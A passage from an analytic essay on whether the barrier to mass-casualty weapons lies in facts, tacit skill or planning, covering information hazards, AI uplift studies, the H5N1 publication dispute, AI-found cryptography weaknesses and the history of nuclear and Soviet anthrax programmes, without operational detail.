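# Where Dangerous Knowledge Lies: Facts, Know-How, or Planning and Integration

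## The question and the terms it needs

Governments, scientific journals and AI companies try to keep some knowledge away from people who might use it to kill on a large scale. Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people can use the same research for peaceful purposes or misuse it for warfare or terrorism (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*). Early controls dealt mainly with equipment and materials. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) describes how policymakers later began to worry about research itself and what a published paper might reveal. Chatbots have since renewed that worry, because a reader who cannot follow a paper can now ask a chatbot for help with it.

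If every fact a harmful project needs is already in a public library, is anything dangerous left to withhold?

Someone who thinks the danger lies in facts will say that little can be done after publication except to guard the facts that are still unpublished. Writers on the subject call the risk from spreading true information an information hazard. Someone who thinks the danger lies in skill will say that publications never contained the important part, since reading about a laboratory technique does not make anyone able to perform it. Others think the danger lies in planning and integration. Planning means choosing a workable route, ordering its steps and changing course when one of them fails. Integration means making the separate stages work together in one place, with the people and equipment at hand. Jefferson and colleagues report an analogy from a workshop they held, that although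 manufacturers build aeroplanes from well-understood parts, a member of the public could not necessarily build one and carry passengers in it.

The same argument appears in the debate about AI. When AI companies began to warn about biological weapons in 2023, sceptics replied that all the necessary information was on Google. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answers that this was never true. He writes that genomes are freely available, but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. He adds that the concern is "not merely fixed or static knowledge", because a model might guide an average person through a long process and help to fix it when it went wrong. His reply covers facts, skill and planning.

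Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, also thinks that facts are overrated, but she comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that a model's instructions are simply more written information. They do not give the reader laboratory skill, and a reader without training cannot tell when they are wrong. So the two agree that written information is not enough, but disagree about whether a model can supply the rest. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that AI makes a significant difference if the hard part is finding information, and less of one, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

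### Bread

Baking bread is a harmless example that involves all three components. The ratio of water to flour is a discrete fact, which one person can tell another in a few words without losing anything. A recipe is explicit knowledge, which covers anything that people have written down or could write down, including step-by-step instructions. Kneading is a skill. A beginner can read that the dough should feel smooth and elastic and still be unable to tell by touch whether it does.

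A baker can know every fact and have excellent technique and still open the shop late with only twelve loaves. Having forty on the shelf at seven in the morning also requires choosing breads the oven can handle, starting the doughs in the right order, and having some idea what to do when the kitchen is cold and nothing rises. The recipe needs adjusting too, because it came from someone else's kitchen, with different flour and a different oven.

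This is why all three answers can be partly true. A project can fail if any one component is missing, and which one is missing depends on the project and who is attempting it.

### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known account of the difference between knowing facts and having a skill. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the view, now called intellectualism, that knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several of his arguments.

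The most famous argument is a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always meant consulting a truth first. A person can consult a truth well or badly, for instance by picking the wrong maxim for the situation. To do it well, the person would have to consult another truth, and so on, and nobody would ever get started. Critics answer that people often use what they know without consulting anything. Someone leaving a room, for example, turns the doorknob without first reflecting that knobs open doors. This answer blocks the simplest version of the regress, but philosophers have since built others.

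Ryle also argued that telling a stupid player a set of truths would never be enough to make him clever. Know-how comes in degrees, unlike knowledge of a fact. A person can partly know how to bake, but cannot partly know that the shop opens at seven. Ryle summarized the difference as "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", the first quickly and the second slowly. This last argument probably matters most for deciding what to withhold, because a fact can spread in an afternoon and cannot then be taken back. Each person who wants a skill has to build it up again, which takes time and often a teacher.

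Not every philosopher accepts the distinction. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a pupil can correctly believe an instructor who points at a swimmer and says "that is a way you could swim", yet still sink. Intellectualists, who defend this kind of account, reply that the pupil knows the same truth as the swimmer but does not grasp it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it is know-how under another name. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls the proposal highly contested and notes that it prompted rival theories on both sides.

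If Stanley and Williamson were right, skill would count as knowledge of a truth, but reading that truth would still not be enough to give a pupil a practical grasp of it. In one version of the theory, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares practical understanding to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that the system can already carry out. On this view, written instructions fail when their steps are too large for the reader. "Knead until ready" is useless to a beginner, but a teacher who could keep splitting that step into smaller ones might get the beginner a good part of the way. The philosophy does not settle how far this can go, which is a question for experiments.

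### Why some knowledge stays unsaid

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, called this sort of knowledge tacit and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". The remark leaves open whether such knowledge goes untold because nobody has tried to put it into words or because nobody could.

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career separating these cases. His first paper, in 1974, was about scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. An earlier dissertation on the same work had compared the process to learning a language rather than collecting separate bits of information. Decades later, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins admitted to having conflated three different things in all his earlier writing on the subject.

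Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time, and much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which Collins also uses in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Collins thinks science could in principle explain this kind of knowledge, although a written explanation would not keep a beginner upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people pick it up by living among those who have it. Collins sees no way to make it explicit by small steps from what anyone knows now, but does not rule out that some genius will find one.

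All three feel the same to a person who lacks them, because the remedy for each is to spend time with someone who knows. They also usually occur together, so it is a mistake to ask which kind of knowledge a baker has.

Bread-making is a disputed case in this literature. Gourlay retells a story made famous by the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, in which a team's first prototype of a home bread-making machine made poor bread. A master baker could not tell the team what was wrong, so a team member became the baker's apprentice and noticed that the baker twisted the dough as well as stretching it. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the team had drawn out the baker's tacit knowledge and built it into the machine and its manual.

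Ribeiro and Collins, in *The bread-making machine* (2007), tested that conclusion by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They found that the machine mimics the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions. The rest of its success depends on what other people contribute, and the master baker does not need those people. The twist looks relational, because once somebody had seen it, one sentence was enough to pass it on. On Collins's analysis, judging whether a loaf is good enough is collective, and no part of the machine does it. Still, people with no training can make bread with the machine, although nobody ever wrote down most of what the baker knew, so a tool can reduce the need for a skill without capturing it.

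Writers on biological weapons have adapted these categories. Revill and Jefferson, who argue that threat assessments neglect tacit knowledge, use the terms weak, somatic and communal. Weak tacit knowledge corresponds to Collins's relational kind, which could be written down but has not been, because people are unable or unwilling to do so or because it is impractical. Somatic means the same in both schemes.

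The match between collective and communal is looser. Collins uses "collective" for what people absorb from living in a society, while Revill and Jefferson use "communal" for a narrower, more practical idea, what specialists from different disciplines build up by working together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes communal knowledge as more than the sum of what the team's members know. No member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up.

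Some doubt that communal knowledge is anything more than what the individual members know. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from one another, not that any knowledge belongs to a group. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, who think tacit knowledge in general is a weaker barrier than its reputation suggests, allow that the communal kind can reduce to the weak and somatic kinds. If communal knowledge is only a large number of individual skills and unwritten tips, a patient outsider could in principle collect it piece by piece, but if it exists only while a team works together, the outsider has to form a team and wait for the knowledge to develop.

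### Uplift, and for whom

AI researchers measure a model's contribution as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, take those resources to be the internet, as does Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), because the internet is the easiest alternative to reach. In a typical trial, one group works with the model and another with the internet only, and the researchers compare the results.

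Because uplift is a comparison, a model provides none by stating an alarming fact that anyone could have found in a minute. It can also provide a lot without stating anything new. Anthropic notes that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help a person who gets stuck. Someone who would have spent a month sorting good sources from bad and then given up gains a good deal from a model that sorts them correctly. So repeating public information is not necessarily harmless. The baseline also depends partly on researchers' choices. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to tell their internet-only group to avoid the AI summaries that now appear in ordinary Google searches.

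The size of the uplift depends on who receives the help, as an invented example from the bakery illustrates. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of finding a sound recipe, a 20% chance of handling the dough properly and a 20% chance of getting the timing right. If these are independent, the chance of a good loaf is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. A guaranteed sound recipe raises it to 4%. A professional with the same chance of finding a sound recipe, but a 95% chance on each of the other two, goes from about 45% to about 90%. The recipe doubles the chance of success for both, but in a hundred attempts it gives the beginner two extra good loaves and the professional about forty-five. An hour of teaching that raised the beginner's chance of handling the dough properly to 80% would help the beginner more than the recipe does, but it wouldn't help the professional.

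A novice generally has no training in the field and an expert has advanced training, but researchers draw the line in different places. Zhang and colleagues count people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments as novices. They recruited ten from fields such as English and philosophy, and another 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a 153-person laboratory trial in which 84% of participants scored ten or lower on a 30-point scale of biology experience, although half were from biological fields. Anthropic worries about people with "basic STEM backgrounds". A result for a philosophy graduate may not hold for a second-year biology student, because they lack different knowledge and skills.

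Novices get most of the attention because of an argument about motive. Amodei suggests that few people have both the ability and the desire to carry out a biological attack, since those with the ability are mostly highly trained and have careers to lose. A model that gave the ability to people who already have the desire would remove this protection. Anthropic therefore concentrates its evaluations on non-experts, though it acknowledges that this is far from the only scenario.

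An expert already has the vocabulary, the basic skills and some sense of when an answer is wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects experts to interpret a model's suggestions better than novices do, though they would still have to test those suggestions in the laboratory. But an expert working alone lacks some of the skills a weapon requires, because no one person has every kind. Expert scores in AI trials therefore do not measure what a team could do. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared novices with experts on four of their eight sets of tasks, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

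A state can hire specialists, buy equipment and wait, so it rarely lacks published facts. It more often struggles with organisation. Marris and colleagues point out that each stage of a biological weapons programme, from research through production to testing, needs different people and its own division of labour. Secrecy makes this harder. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, most covert programmes begin with little or no relevant expertise and then, to avoid detection, adopt management styles that hinder learning.

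## When a single fact is the danger

A safe's combination is only a few digits long, but it is all a thief who has reached the safe still needs. If some facts about viruses or computer systems are like this, they are worth guarding, even if the rest of a project takes great skill.

### Data, ideas and attention

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's catalogue of ways true information can do harm. He sorts the risks partly by what one person conveys to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even when nobody supplies the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public.

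Suppose a bakery sells a famous loaf that a competitor wants to copy. The exact recipe is a data hazard for the bakery. If the competitor learns only that the loaf contains no wheat, that fact is an idea hazard, because a good baker who knows such a loaf is possible may work out how to make it. If the recipe has been in an old cookbook for fifty years, available from any library, a newspaper article that mentions the cookbook still creates an attention hazard, because the competitor now knows where to look.

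Bostrom lists attention as a hazard because an adversary looking for the most effective of countless ways to do harm faces a long search, and anyone who publicly points out the promising ones shortens it. Governments sometimes classify compilations of public facts for much the same reason. Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, the book became a bestseller.

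Proof that something is possible can be valuable too. Once the world knew that an atomic bomb worked, later programmes could start without the fear that the effort was hopeless. But Bostrom says the idea may be all the guidance needed by "a suitably prepared developer", such as a physicist with a government budget rather than a typical newspaper reader. He does not estimate how common or serious such harms are, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing.

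### Naming a pandemic virus

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that a single fact could be all that someone lacks to make a biological weapon. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) named two requirements: knowing of a virus that would cause a new pandemic, and getting an infectious sample of it. Twenty years earlier, samples were hard to get because they came only from patients or from laboratories that already had them. Biologists have since learned to make many viruses from their published genetic sequences. If enough people can do that, the main thing they lack is knowing which virus to make.

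Esvelt told the House that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to such a weapon, but that thousands were likely to gain it in the near future. In a paper the next year, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. His remedy is to keep the number of known pandemic viruses as small as possible. In Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he put that number at zero.

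Scientists who want to prevent pandemics are the people most likely to produce the dangerous fact. They collect viruses from animals and run experiments to find out which ones could spread among people. In 2021 the US foreign aid agency, USAID, began DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses, which it closed in 2023. Esvelt fears that work of this kind will succeed in identifying viruses that could spread among people.

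Its defenders reply that nobody can prepare for a virus that nobody has identified. With a list of likely candidates, vaccine developers could start early and surveillance teams would know what to look for. These benefits are real but slow to arrive, because someone has to fund, test and manufacture a vaccine against a disease that may never appear, whereas a published list is available to everyone immediately.

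Sceptics also doubt the predictions, since nobody can ethically test whether a virus would spread among people. But poor predictions would also be of little use to vaccine developers, so this doubt weakens the case for the research as well as the case against it.

Another reply is that someone who knows the name of a dangerous virus still has to make it, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objections to the idea that written instructions can replace laboratory skill apply equally here. Esvelt can accept most of this, because his argument is about people who already have the skill. The disagreement is then about how many such people there are. If tens of thousands could make a virus once they knew its name, then not knowing the name is the main thing stopping them, but if only a few dozen well-run laboratories could, governments might do better to supervise the laboratories.

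### The H5N1 papers

When a real case of this kind arose in 2011, scientists and officials already had a procedure for handling it. In 2004 a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink had published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before scientists carried them out or published them in full. It wanted scientists and journals to do most of the policing themselves, with advice from a national board. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could make recommendations but not enforce them.

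The case concerned H5N1, a bird flu that has killed many of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had each modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

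In December 2011 the board asked the journals to leave out the experimental details. According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the board feared that someone might use the details in a bioterrorist attack, and that more laboratories would take up the work, making an accidental release more likely. NIH agreed, and both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

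Zimmer (2011) reported in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* that the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued for full publication. Racaniello thought that other virologists needed the results to find out what controls transmission, and that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem. The second point is also an argument against the compromise of sharing the details privately with approved researchers, because the list would leave out scientists nobody knew about yet.

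The World Health Organization raised a different concern on December 30, warning that the research could undermine a new international framework under which countries share flu samples and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. The warning appears in the National Academies' *Official Statements*, a dated list of documents from the dispute. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

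The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some revision. NIH explained that the board had considered clarifications in the manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological data, security information and the views of more flu experts. The board now thought that the results had direct practical uses in public health, and that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse them. But its members still asked Fouchier to leave out some further information that he had given them in person, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

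*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. The Dutch government held that its export rules covered Fouchier's manuscript and granted him a licence before *Science* published it in June.

The board had intervened late. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011, so by December every flu laboratory could know that such a virus was possible. In Bostrom's terms, the idea had already spread, and the board could only try to withhold the data. How much that would have helped depends on how quickly a good flu laboratory could have worked out the rest, and the board's members evidently disagreed. No known attack has drawn on either paper, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, since very few people would ever try.

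### Stopping the research instead

US officials have since moved towards preventing such results from being produced at all. In May 2025, a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. On July 20, 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the oversight policies of the previous fourteen years with a prohibition. Federal agencies may not fund research that is intended to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so the H5N1 experiments would probably be ineligible for federal funding today. Most of the seven outcomes have close counterparts in the Fink report.

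Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding, but a single independent board must review it first. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, although officials are considering how to extend it.

Officials count an "information hazard" among the harms that can bring an experiment under the prohibition, so an agency could now refuse to fund a study because of what other people might learn from it. For publication, they only suggest that journals consider a stricter review than usual. They also exempt purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. If Esvelt is right, this exemption is a large gap because a reliable prediction is dangerous wherever it comes from.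 A defender of the exemption could say that a design remains a guess until someone tests it, and that the prohibition covers the test.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director welcomed the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Many scientists were less positive. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and better training instead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules worry that the vague wording will confuse researchers about what they can do.

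Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* stated in September 2026 that research NIH has flagged will stay on hold until the agency's own requirements are in place.

### Software flaws and the cryptography announcement

Security researchers routinely handle dangerous facts. A flaw in a popular program may be a single mistaken line, and it remains in every copy until the maker releases a fix and users install it. Someone who already knows how to break into computers may need only to learn of the flaw. Researchers who find one therefore usually tell the maker privately and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. Virologists have no equivalent custom, because nobody can correct a weakness in human immunity that quickly.

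Even a patched flaw can do a lot of damage. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread around the world through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw and kept it for its own use until someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it.

Weaknesses in the mathematics behind an encryption method are harder to repair than flaws in a single program, because everyone who relies on the method has to replace it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

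The announcement contains almost no data in Bostrom's sense, but it does convey an idea and direct attention. Readers learn that there is something to find, that it lies in the mathematics rather than in anyone's programming, and that AI models helped to find it. The companies also wrote that the findings do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and that they are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. The Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. These reassurances are useful to the public, but each one also slightly shortens the search for anyone trying to rediscover the findings, because it rules out a place to look.

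The companies had planned to move their systems to the new standards several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the announcement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. That seems right, but companies do not usually bring forward such a large job by years unless they think the old deadline was too late.

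However, they could hardly have kept quiet. Thousands of organisations have to change their encryption, and few will hurry without a reason. Delay is also risky, because someone who records encrypted messages today can read them later if the method fails. Three federal bodies had already mentioned the discoveries in a public notice on December 2 and found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA alone called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Vague warnings do harm too, and by that point silence would have left people guessing.

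The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was genuine, but independent cryptographers cannot check how serious it is. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Bostrom quotes an older form of this complaint from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets tend to overrate the danger of publishing them because their power comes from those secrets.

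### When withholding a fact helps

Secrecy works best for a fact that others would take a long time to rediscover. Neither the flu results nor the cryptographic weaknesses clearly meet that standard. Two laboratories got similar flu results at about the same time, and two AI companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses, although they have not disclosed whether these were the same ones. The companies also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. An AI developer who removes a fact from a model's training data has a similar problem if the model can infer it from the remaining data.

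If others will find the fact anyway, keeping it secret only delays its discovery, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. A software maker may need only a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves until the middle of 2027. For a virus that has never infected anyone, there may be no vaccine project that could use the extra time, and then the case for secrecy depends on the hope that the delay will be very long.

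A fact also matters less when another would work just as well. Attackers who don't know about one software flaw can often use a different one, or a stolen password, so hiding a single flaw seldom keeps a determined group out for good. Esvelt's argument is strong on this point because, if nobody knows of a virus that would cause a new pandemic, the first one identified has no substitute. Identifying a tenth would probably add much less to the danger.

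Even a fact that is hard to find and has no substitute is dangerous only in the hands of people who have everything else they need to use it. Intelligence agencies, for example, can exploit a weakness in cryptography because they have mathematicians, computers and recorded messages. The people equipped to use the H5N1 papers were mostly other flu researchers, so the board's fear of accidents is more plausible than its fear of terrorists, since an accident doesn't require anyone to mean harm. A novice who learns the name of a dangerous virus is more like the beginner in the bakery, for whom a good recipe made little difference.

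## Hands-on know-how in weapons programmes

Even governments with thousands of trained staff have taken years to make a weapon after obtaining detailed descriptions of it. These cases are the main reason many scholars of weapons programmes came to see skill, rather than information, as the barrier.

### Could the bomb be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that weapon designers rely partly on tacit knowledge, which lasts only as long as people practise it and pass it on. If every programme stopped for perhaps two generations, they argued, the textbooks would survive, but anyone who started again would have to reinvent much of the weapon, whatever documents remained. This challenged the usual assumption in writing about nuclear disarmament that nobody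 can uninvent the bomb because the physics is in textbooks. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory's first plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. Even in physics, the team's early work on one central problem was too mathematical, and most of the physical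 intuition it lacked came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British expert on fluid flow.

This shows that the physics known in 1943 was not enough, but some of what the laboratory learned may have been ordinary engineering knowledge that somebody could have written down. So MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. They used judgement to compensate for the programs' limits, and newcomers learned that judgement by working beside experienced designers. A trained physicist needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up, saying "It's too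 dynamic". Another thought that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

The designers had a motive for stressing judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and saying that people can learn this skill only through testing gave them a convenient argument against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem, but reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the computer programs.

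The interviewees also remembered the three years from 1958 when the United States stopped testing. Staff came to trust their calculations more, especially as older colleagues left, and one recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". They still knew how to build a bomb, but they had become worse at recognising their own errors. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

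### Copying a bomb

The history of how the bomb spread is probably better evidence, because it doesn't depend on designers' opinions of their own work. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description and detailed diagram of the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet team decided to copy it. Stalin gave the project the highest priority, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the American project. Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader, asked for 70 people for the first design centre. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

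Britain took five years to build its bomb, which differed from the one it had set out to copy, even though more than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos. After the war some of them wrote a manual from memory, with a great deal of help from Fuchs, whom nobody yet suspected of spying. But none of them had seen every part of the work, and they could know what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. Planners in 1944 had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 more than 5,000 worked on the programme, over 1,000 of them on the weapon itself.

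China got less help. Two Soviet weapon designers worked there as advisers until 1960, and their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The Chinese programme took about nine years. According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan a complete design that it had already tested, and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master one part of it. An American official reportedly said that having the design, like having a recipe, did not guarantee success at the first attempt.

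However, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country that followed the United States succeeded in its first test. They admit that this counts against a strong version of their argument, because some of these countries should have failed if the knowledge were so local and so hard to recreate. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952, did have early failures. Its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, though relations between the two laboratories were bad. Its first bomb failed so badly that the tower holding it was left standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures provide little evidence about how hard it is to copy an existing design.

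These programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, which was usually a far larger job than designing the weapon. Nobody knows how quickly the designers would have finished with the material available from the start, so the four years the Soviet programme took do not show how long its designers needed to acquire tacit knowledge. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb.

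### Three physicists and a library

In the 1960s Livermore tried to separate the design problem from the rest of building a bomb. Its managers wanted to know whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. In the spring of 1964 they gave the problem to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined a year later. None of the three had worked on weapons. The managers called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb.

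Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, describe the experiment's rules. The physicists could use only unclassified literature. They could ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations and experiments based only on published techniques, but the staff were not to volunteer anything. All communication with the supervising committee was in writing, because managers worried that the physicists might learn something from "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". This sensible precaution suggests that the managers thought a good deal of expert judgement could pass between people without being put into words.

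The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing reports. The following April the laboratory gave them the results of an imaginary test, and the committee held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

Whether the bomb would have worked is less clear. The 1969 report states that the experiment was successful, but censors have removed nearly all the details. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the senior weapon designer who edited the reports, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points to the few uncensored sentences of the laboratory's technical review in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. The reviewers' calculations, using programs that the physicists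 did not have, disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought that the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence the design was a success. He wrote this before the 1969 report became public, and its plain statement of success weakens his conclusion but doesn't remove his doubt about the size of the explosion.

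The experiment does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because its rules excluded the production of nuclear material, engineering and manufacture, which gave the Soviet and British teams most of their trouble. The laboratory's staff also did the experimental work, so the physicists did not need that skill. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with a doctorate in the subject. He also did not believe there was a secret that a spy could carry off on a few sheets of paper. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, he argued that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer than blueprints.

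But the experiment counts against part of their case. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed five years beside experts to become useful. Without experts beside them, Dobson and his colleagues took well under five years to produce a design that at least some experts took seriously. The likely explanation is that the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly efficient weapons, which perform badly if anything is slightly off. A large, simple bomb is more forgiving, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, and needs less judgement. The three physicists also had twenty years of published research and the knowledge that a bomb was possible, both of which Los Alamos had lacked.

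By the 1960s, secrecy no longer reliably kept good physicists from designing a basic bomb, but building one still took much more than a design. By the project's own estimates, the plants for the nuclear material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run them.

### The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk

Biological weapons do not need rare materials or factories as conspicuous as those for nuclear weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks many analysts therefore concluded that they must be easy to make. In her view, these analysts were reasoning from nuclear weapons, where the material is the obvious barrier, and when they found no such barrier in biology they did not look for another. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she explains that she and a colleague looked for one by interviewing people who had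 worked in the American and Soviet programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers.

Her best-known case is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute had designed it, and the government wanted a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce it. As she describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the plant received extensive written protocols and samples of the bacteria, and it had trained staff and state support, but it still took five years to achieve production.

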